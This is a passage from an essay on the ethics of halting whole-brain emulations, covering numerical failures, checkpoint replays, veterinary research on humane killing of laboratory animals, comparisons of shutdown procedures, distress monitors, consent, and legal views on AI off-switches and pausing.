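If $v_j$ is NaN, the current is also NaN, and $v_i$ becomes NaN at the next step. With forward Euler, the NaN spreads at least one connection further at every step, so with a step of 0.1 milliseconds it could cross a chain of 100 neurons in 10 milliseconds. The same happens inside a single detailed neuron, whose hundreds of compartments are joined in this way.

The result would be a patch of silence that spreads to everything electrically connected to the first neuron. It looks a little like the wave in a dying brain, but it moves far faster and needs no final burst of firing. If it spread through the whole emulation, the ending would be close to a clean halt, though the computer would still be calculating NaNs. If it stopped at the edge of a region, the rest of the emulation would keep running in a degraded state.

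### Checkpoints and replays

Operators protect long runs by saving checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a failure. If a save takes $T_s$, failures come every $T_f$ on average, and the program saves at intervals of $T_c$, then the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{T_s}{T_c}+\frac{T_c}{2T_f}.$$

The first term is the cost of saving. The second comes from repeated work, since on average a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains. The total is smallest at

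$$T_c=\sqrt{2\,T_f\,T_s}.$$

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues give a short derivation of this 1974 formula in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). If saving takes one minute and the computer fails once a day, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2\times1440\times1}$, or about 54 minutes. After a failure, the computer would then typically have to repeat 27 minutes of work. The mouse cortex simulation needs 32 seconds of computing per second of brain time, so it would repeat about 50 seconds of brain time. With a failure every three hours, as in the Llama 3 run, the interval shrinks to 19 minutes.

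If an emulation can feel, a restart makes it live through those 50 seconds again, with no memory of the first time. If Bostrom and Shulman are right about repeated runs, any suffering in that stretch counts twice.

A random hardware fault usually causes only one replay, since it is unlikely to recur at the same point. But if the emulation's own calculations caused the crash, restarting may lead to the same crash again. NEST's *Store and restore a network simulation* shows that reloading a saved network with the same random seed produces exactly the same spikes, and that changing the seed changes them. The instructions for NEURON's *SaveState* say that a deterministic simulation should give the same result however many times it is restored, though they call this "more an experimental question than an assertion".

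Suppose a numerical error stops an emulation 30 minutes after each checkpoint, and software restarts it automatically. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* puts recovery at 15 to 30 minutes or more per failure, so each round takes at least 45 minutes. Over a 60-hour weekend, the emulation could go through the same stretch up to 80 times. At the speed of the mouse cortex simulation, it would live the same 56 seconds each time, for a total of up to about 75 minutes. If those 56 seconds ended in a seizure or a panic, the restarts could turn less than a minute of distress into the worst event of the emulation's existence. It would remember none of the repetitions, because each restart would return it to the checkpoint.

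Silent corruption can have the same effect, because a checkpoint saved after the error contains it. Saxena and colleagues find that when errors take a very long time to detect, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection time.

Current simulators don't always restore a run exactly. NEST cannot save its complete state, and it cannot store and restore runs spread over several MPI processes at all. Hans Ekkehard Plesser, one of its developers, told a user that a reload loses any spikes in transit, restarts the random numbers from a different point and discards some internal settings of the neuron models. For the first few milliseconds after an emulation was resumed this way, its neurons would miss signals that were in transit when it was paused. NEURON saves pending spikes, and its *BBSaveState* can restore a large run on a different number of processors.

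### Which failures resemble a halt

Sorted by whether the emulation goes on computing, the failures divide fairly cleanly.

| Failure | What still runs afterwards | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The only processor dies, or the program aborts | nothing | clean halt |
| One machine dies in a synchronized run | the others, for up to about a millisecond of brain time | clean halt or pause |
| Fault-tolerant hardware loses cores or packets | everything else | degraded run |
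| An analogue chip loses power | the circuits, perhaps for seconds of brain time | short degraded run |
| Silent corruption | everything | degraded run, often too slight to matter |
| NaN in a spiking network | everything except the affected neurons | degraded run |
| NaN among electrically coupled neurons | a shrinking part | degraded run, possibly ending in silence |

An automatic restart can follow any of these, and it repeats whatever came between the checkpoint and the failure.

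On today's large clusters, failures probably end in a halt most of the time, because one broken GPU tends to stop the whole job. But the statistics are biased towards halts, since operators count a failure when it interrupts a job, and a degraded run that reaches its scheduled end may never be counted.

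## Research on humane killing of animals

Unlike computer operators stopping a program, veterinarians judge a method of killing by what the animal may feel before it becomes insensible, meaning unable to feel. They have had many opportunities to study this. According to *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents*, scientists may use more than 100 million rats and mice a year, and most of them are killed.

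### What makes a method humane

The main American standard comes from the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA). In its current guidelines, AVMA (2020) lists 14 criteria for judging a method. Eight of them are mostly about other things, such as the operator's safety, the law and the risk to scavengers that eat the carcass. The other six bear directly on the animal:

- how much pain and distress the method causes
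- how long the animal takes to lose consciousness
- how reliable the method is
- whether its effect is irreversible
- whether it suits the animal's species, age and health
- whether people can keep the equipment in working order

Under the American Veterinary Medical Association's (AVMA) 2020 euthanasia guidelines, a method is "acceptable" if it consistently produces a humane death on its own, and "acceptable with conditions" if it needs something more to do so, such as a skilled operator or a second method to ensure death. The AVMA planned to begin revising the guidelines in spring 2026 and expected this to take two to three years, so the 2020 edition still applies.

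The National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (1992) contains an older official list of 12 criteria, which overlaps heavily with AVMA's but adds that a method should not frighten other animals nearby. The Council says a method must first depress the brain and quickly make the animal unconscious. After that, the way the animal dies matters much less, and a heart that beats on for a while doesn't make the method inhumane. The Council rejects curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, because a paralysed animal may look peaceful while it is still aware.

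### Telling when an animal has stopped feeling

Nobody can observe the moment when an animal becomes insensible, so researchers rely on outward signs. In rodents, they usually test the righting reflex, which makes a conscious rat turn over when laid on its back. The AVMA lists six signs that a land animal is definitely conscious, including standing, blinking spontaneously and following a moving object with its eyes. Before treating an animal as unconscious or brain-dead, an observer should confirm that it doesn't breathe rhythmically and doesn't blink when something touches its eye or lashes. An animal can easily meet neither set of criteria, for example if it has collapsed but still breathes.

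Movement is a poor guide to whether an animal is aware. Anaesthetics abolish awareness and memory at less than half the concentration needed to stop movement, so an unconscious animal may still kick or even cry out. Sedation can also keep an animal still while it remains aware of its surroundings.

An animal can respond to injury without feeling pain. Nerve endings called nociceptors detect damage, and the spinal cord can make a limb pull away without input from the brain. The AVMA quotes the International Association for the Study of Pain, which holds that activity in these pathways "is not pain, which is always a psychological state."

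The AVMA says an EEG can't show exactly when an animal loses consciousness, although it records the brain itself and so would seem to be a better guide. The AVMA accepts that the loss must happen at some point between the end of behavioral responses and a flat EEG. Researchers have argued about that interval in decapitated rats for half a century.

### The dispute over decapitation

Scientists decapitate rats mainly when drugs or gases would spoil the tissue they want to study. In 1975, Mikeska and Klemm recorded the EEGs of six rats after decapitation. The EEGs looked activated for an average of 13.6 seconds, ranging from 5.6 to 29.5 (Turner 2023, *The Most Gentle of Lethal Methods*). Mikeska and Klemm concluded this was consistent with discomfort and pain. The veterinary association then advised against decapitating laboratory animals, and recommended that anyone who had to do it drop the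 head into liquid nitrogen at once.

Some critics argued that this activity doesn't look like a rat's normal EEG response to a painful stimulus. Others pointed out that similar activity appears under deep anaesthesia, in both intact brains and severed heads. Van Rijn and colleagues later saw it in anaesthetized rats too.

This is a good reply to Mikeska and Klemm, but it doesn't show that the awake rats felt nothing. If an activated EEG can occur with or without feeling, it is weak evidence either way.

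Estimates of how long a brain can stay conscious without fresh blood are more useful. Derr concluded in 1991 that the oxygen in a decapitated rat's brain would fall too low for consciousness within 2.7 seconds, and Holson put the limit at three to six seconds. These estimates are plausible, since the men in the inflatable-collar experiments blacked out almost as quickly. The veterinary association dropped its objection in 2000. But a few seconds with a severed neck could still be very unpleasant.

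Researchers have also flashed lights at severed heads to see whether the visual cortex responds. According to *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents*, Cartner, Barlow and Ness found that brain activity in mice took 10 to 20 seconds to fall significantly after decapitation. But the visual cortex responds to flashes even under the anaesthetic desflurane, so a response doesn't prove that the animal sees anything.

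Researchers have continued to debate whether decapitation is humane. *Humane issues surrounding decapitation reconsidered* (2010) argued that newer findings challenged the belief that it is. In 2013, a team in New Zealand decapitated ten rats under light anaesthesia and found that their EEGs shifted towards faster frequencies for 10 to 15 seconds. Kongara, one of the researchers, told Discover that the team attributed this shift to the cortex responding to pain (*Are Humans Still Briefly Conscious After Decapitation?*).

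But these rats were anaesthetized, so the result can't show how long an awake rat stays conscious after the cut. It suggests that signals of injury can still affect the cortex, and that the cut would hurt an animal that was conscious when those signals arrived. The total strength of the EEG also fell, so part of the shift may have occurred because slow waves faded sooner than fast ones.

*A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents* recommends assuming the longer durations until someone settles the matter. That is a sensible rule for protecting animals, though the true duration for rats is probably just a few seconds.

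Even that figure applies only to brains that fail quickly without oxygen. Turner cites a study in which the severed heads of eels showed signs of life for up to eight hours. The AVMA therefore recommends destroying a fish's brain immediately after decapitation.

### What rats do when they can leave

In 1992, the National Research Council called carbon dioxide rapid, painless and humane. It is still the most common method of killing laboratory rats and mice, according to *A Practical Diagnostic Approach to Non-Drowning Asphyxia in Animals* (2026), but the evidence against it has grown considerably.

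The AVMA describes three ways the gas can cause distress. It forms an acid on the moist surfaces of the eyes and airways, which can hurt. It causes air hunger, the feeling of not getting enough air. It also acts directly on channels in the amygdala that are involved in fear, and mice showed less fear of the gas when researchers removed or blocked these channels.

People start to feel air hunger at about 8% carbon dioxide, and it becomes severe at about 15%. Concentrations of 30% or more cause deep anaesthesia, and most nociceptors in people, rats and cats begin to respond at about 40%. So if an operator fills the chamber gradually, the animal may lose consciousness before the gas becomes painful.

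Gradual filling does much less about air hunger. If the gas flows in at $f$ chamber volumes a minute and mixes evenly, its concentration after $t$ minutes is

$$C(t)=1-e^{-ft}.$$

This gives the following times:

| Flow per minute | 8% (air hunger begins) | 15% (severe air hunger) | 30% (deep anaesthesia) | 40% (nociceptors respond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the chamber | 25 seconds | 49 seconds | 107 seconds | 153 seconds |
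| 50% of the chamber | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 43 seconds | 61 seconds |

At the slower flow, a rat could be short of breath for well over a minute before the gas reached an anaesthetic concentration. The faster flow shortens this to about half a minute. The air-hunger thresholds come from people and may differ in rats. The pain threshold is also uncertain, because neurons in a pain-sensing part of the brainstem have fired more at a concentration of only 25%.

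Researchers test how much rodents dislike carbon dioxide by letting them leave a chamber that contains it. In one type of test, a hungry rat can stay and eat or give up the food and leave. In another, the only way out leads to a brightly lit compartment, which rodents avoid. Rats and mice give up food to avoid concentrations of about 15%, in some tests after as long as 24 hours without eating. *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents* describes an experiment by Niel and colleagues in which the gas flowed in at rates from 3% to 27% of the chamber's volume per minute. At every rate, all the rats left before losing consciousness.

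This is much better evidence about feeling than an EEG, because the rats gave up something they wanted. The strength of the aversion is harder to measure. Kirkden and colleagues expected hungrier rats to tolerate more gas, but beyond about seven hours without food the rats became less willing to stay. The gas also makes animals unsteady, so a rat may lose the ability to leave while it can still suffer.

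Other species react differently. Many chickens and turkeys will enter 60% carbon dioxide for food or company. Pigs accept 30% for a food reward but refuse 90%, even after a day without food. In another test, however, pigs found a shock from an electric prod worse than breathing 90% carbon dioxide.

Newer work mostly compares carbon dioxide with anaesthetics. *Mouse aversion to induction with isoflurane using the drop method* (2024) summarises earlier evidence that mice dislike the anaesthetic gas isoflurane, but less than carbon dioxide. *A Practical Diagnostic Approach to Non-Drowning Asphyxia in Animals* reports less damage and disturbance in the body with isoflurane, sevoflurane or pentobarbital. This fits the case against carbon dioxide, but tissue damage is only indirect evidence of what an animal felt.

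### Anaesthetic overdose

An anaesthetic overdose follows the Council's preferred order because it depresses the brain before it stops breathing and the heart. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Agents and Methods of Euthanasia by Species*, which adapts the AVMA's table, lists injected barbiturates in the first group of methods for rodents. It lists carbon dioxide, inhaled anaesthetics and decapitation in the second group, which the AVMA accepts with conditions.

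The usual barbiturate is pentobarbital. It strengthens the action of the transmitter GABA and, as Charpier describes, can flatten the EEG while leaving neurons able to fire. After an injection into the abdomen, rodents take about 104 to 140 seconds to lose the righting reflex and 283 to 485 seconds to stop breathing and lose their heartbeat. This is far slower than decapitation, but an animal that becomes insensible after two minutes won't suffer during the next few, provided that it doesn't wake up.

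The two minutes between a pentobarbital injection and unconsciousness may be unpleasant. Pentobarbital solution is highly alkaline, with a pH of about 10, and may sting inside the abdomen. Rats that received it without a local anaesthetic showed more activity in pain pathways of the spinal cord. Adding a local anaesthetic reduced writhing without delaying unconsciousness. Dutton and colleagues saw no signs of pain in mice, but they injected the drug into a hind paw and looked only for a few behaviors, such as abdominal writhing.

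Handling causes stress too. Injecting a rat usually takes two people, one to hold it and one to inject it. The National Research Council prefers an injection into a vein, which works quickly and smoothly. Injecting into the abdomen requires a higher dose, and animals may stagger and struggle as the drug takes effect. An injection intended for the heart can cause a slow and painful death if it misses. Too weak a dose can leave an animal so deeply unconscious that it looks dead, and it may later recover. Both standards therefore tell operators to verify death.

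Inhaled anaesthetics don't require an injection, but the evidence on whether animals find them unpleasant is mixed. In some experiments, animals stayed in the gas until they lost consciousness, either to eat or to avoid a bright compartment, while in others they fled. Rats and mice avoid an anaesthetic more strongly the second time they breathe it. This is a particular problem in laboratories, where many animals have already been anaesthetised for surgery.

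### Quick deaths and calm ones

The AVMA acknowledges that veterinarians disagree about whether a quick death with brief, acute distress is better than a slower one with little sign of aversion. Time to insensibility can't settle this because it doesn't measure how bad the experience is. Two minutes of growing drowsy would be better than 20 seconds of suffocation, and most people would probably choose the drowsiness for themselves.

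In experiments, species have reacted differently to nitrogen and argon, which have no smell or taste and kill by displacing oxygen. In one experiment, pigs put their heads into argon with less than 2% oxygen to reach food. They stayed until they lost their balance, and after recovering they freely went back. Rats always left before they lost consciousness, typically when oxygen fell to about 7%.

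The pigs' return is some of the best evidence that early oxygen loss need not be distressing, which EEG recordings alone could not show. This evidence covers only the period until the pigs became unsteady. In another experiment, some pigs exposed to argon gasped or tried to escape, though fewer did so than with mixtures containing carbon dioxide. Rats can detect even small changes in oxygen, which may be why they leave. So distress may depend less on the brain's loss of oxygen than on whether the animal notices it and becomes alarmed.

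Differences in reliability also make it hard to rank methods by speed. Breaking a mouse's neck, called cervical dislocation, reduces brain activity within 5 to 10 seconds when done correctly, which is faster than decapitation. But it failed 21% of the time in the work covered by *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents*. A common mistake is to break the spine too low. When Carbone and colleagues tested a break in the middle of the back, it never killed the mouse on its own.

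Suppose that a successful dislocation takes 7.5 seconds and a decapitation takes 15, the midpoints of the ranges for mice. If a failed dislocation leaves the mouse conscious for $F$ seconds, the average times are equal when

$$0.79\times7.5+0.21\,F=15,$$

which gives an $F$ of about 43 seconds. If failures last longer than that, decapitation is quicker on average. Even this is too generous to dislocation, because a second with a broken back is probably worse than a second after a clean cut. An operator who judged the method only by its successes would get the ranking wrong.

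### How stopping an emulation differs

Many of these problems come from acting on a living body. Nobody has to catch an emulation, hold it down or put it in an unfamiliar box before halting it. Halting it also doesn't cut nerves or form acid on the eyes. It would cause pain from an injury only if the builders had simulated the injury and the pathways that respond to it, and the program kept running long enough for the signals to arrive.

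Every method of killing animals takes some time to work. Even focused microwaves, which American laboratories are allowed to use to kill rodents by rapidly heating the brain, take an estimated 100 to 330 milliseconds to make a mouse unconscious. A clean halt of an emulation has no such interval, so time to unconsciousness is not a useful criterion for judging it. Reliability still matters, because part of the machine might keep running.

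Veterinary methods of producing and detecting insensibility are also hard to transfer to emulations. Loss of the righting reflex can't serve as a sign of insensibility in an emulation without a body. Pentobarbital works through particular GABA receptors, so a simulated dose would do nothing in a model that left out their response to the drug.

Aversion tests might work better if the emulation could leave a degraded run or remember one. Rats and mice avoid an anaesthetic more strongly the second time, presumably because they remember the first. An emulation restored from a checkpoint saved before a fault would not remember the fault, so the operator could not judge how bad it had been from the emulation's willingness to go through it again.

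## Ways of halting an emulation compared

An operator has more ways to stop an emulation than a veterinarian has to euthanize an animal, and most of them need only a software command. The table compares eight procedures, assuming that the emulation can feel and that nobody has told it about the halt.

| Procedure | Activity after the order to stop | Can the emulation see it coming? | Can the operator undo it? | If it goes wrong |
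|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized halt between time steps | none | no | only by going back to an older checkpoint | part of the machine runs on |
| Synchronized halt with the state saved | none | no | yes | part runs on, or the file is faulty |
| Halt during simulated sleep or anaesthesia | sleep or sedation, perhaps for minutes | perhaps, as drowsiness | yes, if saved | the emulation wakes, or is awake and can't show it |
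| Slowing the clock, then a halt | normal | only by watching the outside world | yes, if saved | it keeps running slowly |
| Fading out the senses, then a halt | normal, with less and less input | yes | yes, if saved | an alert emulation stays in the dark |
| Switching off brain regions one by one | degraded run | probably, from the first losses | only from an earlier checkpoint | it stalls halfway |
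| Simulating a natural death | failing activity, if the model includes it | probably | only from an earlier checkpoint | the death is worse than a natural one |
| Cutting power to analogue hardware | uncontrolled, perhaps for seconds of brain time | no | only if someone copied the state first | the circuits fail unevenly |

### Stopping the whole machine at once

In a synchronized halt, no state follows the last one, so on an ordinary computer the halt adds no experience. The main danger is that some processors miss the order to stop. To reduce this risk, the operator can tell every process to stop at the same step, slightly in the future, and then check that they all report that step as their last. In a synchronized simulator such as NEST, a process that missed the order would soon stall anyway, waiting for spikes from the others. The check matters much more on hardware that keeps running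 when parts of it stop.

Saving the state makes a mistaken halt reversible, so an operator has little reason not to do it unless the emulation has asked never to run again. But the saved file has to be complete. The simulator NEST, for example, loses spikes in transit when it reloads a network, so the operator should first test the procedure on a model too simple to feel anything.

Slowing the clock makes no difference to a closed emulation, but it helps the operator. If people or software need $R$ seconds to notice a problem and react, and the emulation covers $s$ seconds of its own time per second on the wall clock, the problem lasts at least

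$$t=sR$$

seconds for the emulation. With a reaction time of ten seconds, that is about 0.3 seconds at the speed of the mouse cortex simulation. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain, it is 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. It therefore makes sense to slow a fast emulation before trying anything risky.

An emulation in conversation with people would notice the slowdown. At a hundredth of normal speed, a minute of someone's speech would seem to it to last 0.6 seconds. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg raised the question of whether human emulations have "time-rate rights", which would entitle them to run in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society. Slowing an emulation for a few minutes before a halt would hardly violate such a right, though slowing it for years might.

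### Sedation before the halt

The argument for sedating an emulation before halting it is that the halt can fail. If half the machine keeps running, a sedated emulation would presumably suffer less than an alert one. Veterinary standards also call for animals to be insensible before they die.

The argument against it is that every emulation would go through the sedation, while only those whose halt failed could benefit. The dose might be wrong, or the drug might stop the simulated body from moving without dulling awareness. Suppose a halt fails with probability $p$ and then causes $b$ seconds of distress, of which sedation would prevent a share $r$. Suppose also that the sedation itself goes wrong with probability $q$ and causes $c$ seconds of distress. Sedation reduces the expected distress only if

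$$p\,r\,b>q\,c.$$

Nobody knows the real values. If one halt in 1,000 failed and caused ten minutes of distress, and sedation prevented 90% of it, sedation would prevent an average of 0.54 seconds of distress per halt. If one sedation in 50 went wrong and caused a minute of distress, sedation would also cause an average of 1.2 seconds per halt. On these figures, sedating every emulation would do more harm than good. For sedation to prevent at least as much distress as it caused, at least one halt in 450 would have to fail.

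Sedation may also give the least protection in the most severe failures. A drug like pentobarbital works by strengthening inhibition, so a fault that removes the inhibitory neurons also removes much of the drug's sedative effect.

Halting an emulation during its ordinary sleep avoids an extra period of running in an altered state, because it would have slept anyway. A fault could still wake it, and some emulations may never sleep. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company resets Emma to a rested state instead of letting her sleep, because running her while she sleeps costs money.

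Sandberg suggests a narrower measure for emulated animals. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones, because programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. He also told Live Science that builders might omit pain systems from the model. Bradley and Saad object that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function. Their objection is serious if the pain centre is disabled for life, but weak if it is disabled only for the last minute before a halt.

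A painkiller wouldn't prevent every kind of suffering, however, as Ars Technica points out. The students who disliked fainting complained of helplessness and disorientation, which a painkiller would not relieve. Removing pain signals means removing connections or activity, which could have side effects.

If a machine reliably stops as a whole, sedating the emulation first probably adds more risk than it removes. Sedation is more attractive on analogue or fault-tolerant hardware, where a partial stop is more likely, provided that someone has shown it works. An emulation that is already in distress should be paused without sedation, since waiting for a sedative to take effect would prolong the distress.

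### Gradual shutdowns

Fading out the senses only partly resembles falling asleep, because people who fall asleep also become less alert. If an operator faded out only the sensory input, an emulation with the constant background activity of a real brain would stay awake in growing darkness and silence. It would have good reason to be frightened, especially if nobody had explained what was happening. The fly models would avoid this harm because their activity stops without stimulation.

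Switching off brain regions one at a time deliberately creates a degraded run, though it may also look gentle because the emulation's behavior would fade gradually. If an operator switched off the mouse cortex simulation's 86 regions at one per second of simulated time, the procedure would take about 45 minutes of real time. Throughout, the remaining regions would be losing input, including inhibition.

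No order of switching off an emulation's regions is known to be safe. Even losing an excitatory connection could cause a false alarm in Thaler's five-connection creature, so switching off the excitatory regions first would not guarantee calm. If the regions that control movement were switched off first, the emulation might look peaceful while the rest of it was still aware. The National Research Council rejects curare as a way to kill animals for the same reason.

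Shutting down an emulation region by region makes sense only on a machine that can't stop as a whole, and then the operator should do it as fast as possible. Starting with the regions that support experience would work if neuroscientists knew which regions those were. But shutting down the other regions gradually after that would serve no purpose, so the operator might as well stop everything together.

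Simulating a natural death has even fewer advantages as a way of stopping an emulation. An emulation that models ion pumps but not synaptic failure could have a worse death than a living brain. Researchers might still want to simulate a death as an experiment. Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether a human emulation may volunteer for painful or even lethal experiments, on the understanding that a backup will replace the suffering copy. Current views on self-experimentation forbid this, he said, but views about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. The copy would still have suffered even though the backup would not remember the experiment.

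On analogue hardware, the circuits keep changing while the power fades. To avoid this, a design could signal every circuit to hold its neuron at rest before the power goes off, with a backup supply to keep the settings steady until then. If the signal took ten microseconds to reach all the circuits of a BrainScaleS chip, the emulation would go through a tenth of a second of brain time, compared with ten seconds if the power took a millisecond to fade.

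### Monitors and restarts

Most bad endings would probably be accidents, so what the software does when something fails matters more than which halting procedure the operators choose. The safeguards below are design proposals, and nobody has tried them on an emulation that might have feelings.

A monitor could pause the run when activity is abnormal. The machine is the easiest thing to monitor. In each cycle, every process can report how many neurons it updated and whether any voltage was not a number. For Ye's fly model, the software would pause whenever the total number of neurons updated fell below 166,700. This check would rarely raise a false alarm and would catch many degraded runs, but it would miss wrong numbers that look plausible.

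Detecting distress is much harder. Bradley and Saad consider a monitor that keeps Emma out of states known to correspond to pain and suffering in humans. They doubt it would be reliable, because she spends much of her training in states outside the normal human range. The same problem could arise with a damaged emulation, which might well enter states that no living brain has been in. Bradley and Saad add that the company's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself.

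Even a simple prediction can fail, as Gao's low-firing alarm did in the damaged fly models. Seizure-like activity may be a better trigger. Sandberg told Ars Technica that a seizure in an emulated animal might suggest it was not conscious, but that this was getting closer to something worrisome.

A sensitive monitor causes needless pauses, and an insensitive one misses distress. Suppose that one emulated minute in 10,000 is distressing, and that the monitor detects 90% of the distressing minutes but also goes off in 1% of the others. In 10,000 minutes it would produce about 0.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is correct would be

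$$P=\frac{0.9}{0.9+100}\approx0.9\%.$$

That sounds useless, but it may be good enough. If a needless pause costs $F$ and a missed minute of distress costs $M$, the operator should pause when

$$P>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the missed minute is a thousand times worse than a needless pause, the threshold is about 0.1%, and pausing is right even though more than 99% of pauses are needless. A needless pause does little harm in a closed emulation, because the run resumes from exactly the same state, but it does more if the emulation controls a robot or is talking to someone. The monitor would also go off about once every 100 minutes of emulated time, and staff who almost never find anything wrong may stop looking carefully.

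One proposal is to ban automatic restarts, so that after a crash the software would wait until a person had found the cause. This would prevent repeated crashes from the same checkpoint over a weekend. But at the failure rate of the Llama 3 training run, staff would have to investigate about eight crashes a day. A looser rule would allow one automatic restart from each checkpoint. Most random hardware faults would not recur, and no stretch of experience would automatically run more than twice. The looser rule seems reasonable when the records clearly show a hardware failure, but if the cause is unknown, the software should wait for a person.

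One proposal is to review the last activity recorded before the halt. The reviewer needs a recording because rerunning the last few seconds could repeat any distress in them. For Ye's fly model, recording whether each of the 166,700 neurons fired takes one bit per neuron per step. At 10,000 steps a second, that is about 208 megabytes for each second of fly time, so the last ten seconds would fit in 2.1 gigabytes. Recording every neuron's complete state would take about 85 gigabytes. The smaller recording could show a burst of firing or a silent region, but not the voltages that led to it.

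A recording of a human emulation would contain private thoughts, and Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance among the wrongs done to Emma. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a private computer, report any crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. Such an inspector could also review crashes, but if it could feel, erasing its memories might not be acceptable.

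### Guidelines and the power to halt

No published guideline seems to cover how to halt an emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes responsible development of brain emulation, asks developers in its *Ethics Framework* to anticipate failures and set up oversight before they need it. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) calls discarding imperfect emulations during model selection a key ethical issue. Most halts may happen at this stage, since builders would probably try many faulty versions before one worked.

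The nearest recent guidance concerns neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) says that current organoids can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, but are unlikely to be sentient. Participants proposed comparing organoids with simple animals and tracking signs such as sustained rhythms and responses to stimuli. They also proposed making ethical review mandatory for organoids with certain combinations of size, complexity and function. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) similarly recommends that funders, regulators and tissue banks write guidance on which features may indicate sentience, and that institutions log every project and update the entry if plans change.

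Emulation projects could adopt both ideas. Adding neuromodulators or pain pathways to a model might be a trigger, and the log could record how each run ended. But the organoid proposals are about when to become concerned, and neither document describes a humane way to stop.

Guidelines also depend on the people who apply them. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which someone is vulnerable to another person if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from that person, and that person is free to withhold it. A paused emulation fits this definition almost perfectly, because it needs computing time that whoever keeps the file can refuse to provide.

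To illustrate the problem, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop. The child would have a good chance of a decent life, but would carry an implant through which only Balthasar could change their moods and intelligence, or kill them instantly. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably acts justly, and wrong if everyone is cruel. In the real world, it depends on whether institutions can make protecting the child in Balthasar's own interest.

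Chomanski doubts that the obvious institutions for protecting emulations (inspections, punishments and licences for their creators) would work well, because interest groups could capture the licensing body and inspectors have their own interests. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Chomanski prefers competing protection agencies. Emulations would pay these agencies from their earnings and could leave if the service was bad.

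This might protect an emulation that is running, but a paused one can't earn money or change agencies. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of animal emulations and keep part of the damages, which fits a paused emulation's situation better. Chomanski admits that such plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might help limit the problem. A simpler precaution would be to require a second organisation's approval for any deletion.

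### Consent and notice

Operators could ask a human emulation whether it accepts being halted. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they warn that consent is not always sufficient, particularly if someone has engineered it. Bradley and Saad explain that Emma's consent would mean little because the company shapes her values before she can agree to the shaping and deceives her about her situation. Her mind also changes so much that her agreement at one time is weak evidence of what she would accept later.

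These problems are easier to avoid for a single halt than for years of training. An operator can explain a halt in a few sentences and ask for consent shortly beforehand. But an emulation that its owner has trained to be agreeable might agree to anything.

Advance notice gives an emulation time to object and prepare, but also time to be afraid. For routine pauses, an operator could instead ask for standing consent. For example, the emulation might agree to unannounced maintenance pauses of up to a day, and could withdraw its agreement whenever it was running. It would then have no particular moment to dread, and the operator would not have to deceive it.

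An emulation should be given specific notice before it is deleted, since it can't object afterwards. The notice period should be measured in the emulation's subjective time. One subjective week takes about ten minutes on a machine that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, but more than seven months at the speed of the mouse cortex simulation. An emulation should be able to say if it would rather not know the date.

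People might also settle the terms before their brains are scanned. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves personal identity, they could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. If it doesn't, they would be agreeing to terms on someone else's behalf.

### Euthanasia and the duty to resume

According to Gizmodo, Sandberg said in his talk that researchers would have to consider the ethics of euthanising conscious software, including the harm of death itself. For a suffering laboratory animal, the choice is often between killing it and letting it suffer. An operator can also pause an emulated animal and keep the file. Pausing ends the suffering as quickly as deletion does, so suffering alone is not a reason to delete the file. The risk that someone might later resume the animal in the same condition is a better reason.

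Damaged human emulations are a harder case. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. In a 2014 paper quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological person in the same condition, it is also wrong to pull the plug on the emulation. He worries that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need expensive computing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

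Pausing such an emulation would remove most of the expense of running it, an option that doesn't exist for a biological patient. But Sandberg asks whether people should store these emulations indefinitely, and a permanent pause deprives them of their future just as deletion does.

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if some future AI systems become persons with a right to continued existence, United States law could still allow a mandatory off-switch that pauses the system and saves its state, subject to periodic or continual safety review. They compare this switch to quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention. A switch that destroys the system would be much harder to justify. The comparison works only if the pause can end. Without a review date, an operator could call a deletion a pause and never resume the run.

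Some philosophers would say the harm is done when the run stops. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) argues that any temporary shutdown of brain activity irreversibly ends the original conscious experience, even if the brain later works normally. It discusses pigs that recovered from deep cooling without detectable deficits. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes the narrower claim that restoring a certain kind of AI system from an earlier checkpoint could end one history and begin a successor with reconstructed memories. If the argument about shutdowns is right, resuming a halted emulation does not restore its original conscious experience.

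Alexander and Simon have a good reply. Digital systems usually run in clock cycles, so at a fine enough scale they are always pausing, and switching them off only makes one of those pauses longer. If every pause were fatal, an emulation on an ordinary computer would die thousands of times per second of its own time, even if nobody halted it.

Asking the resumed emulation wouldn't settle the dispute. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, remain enthusiastic.

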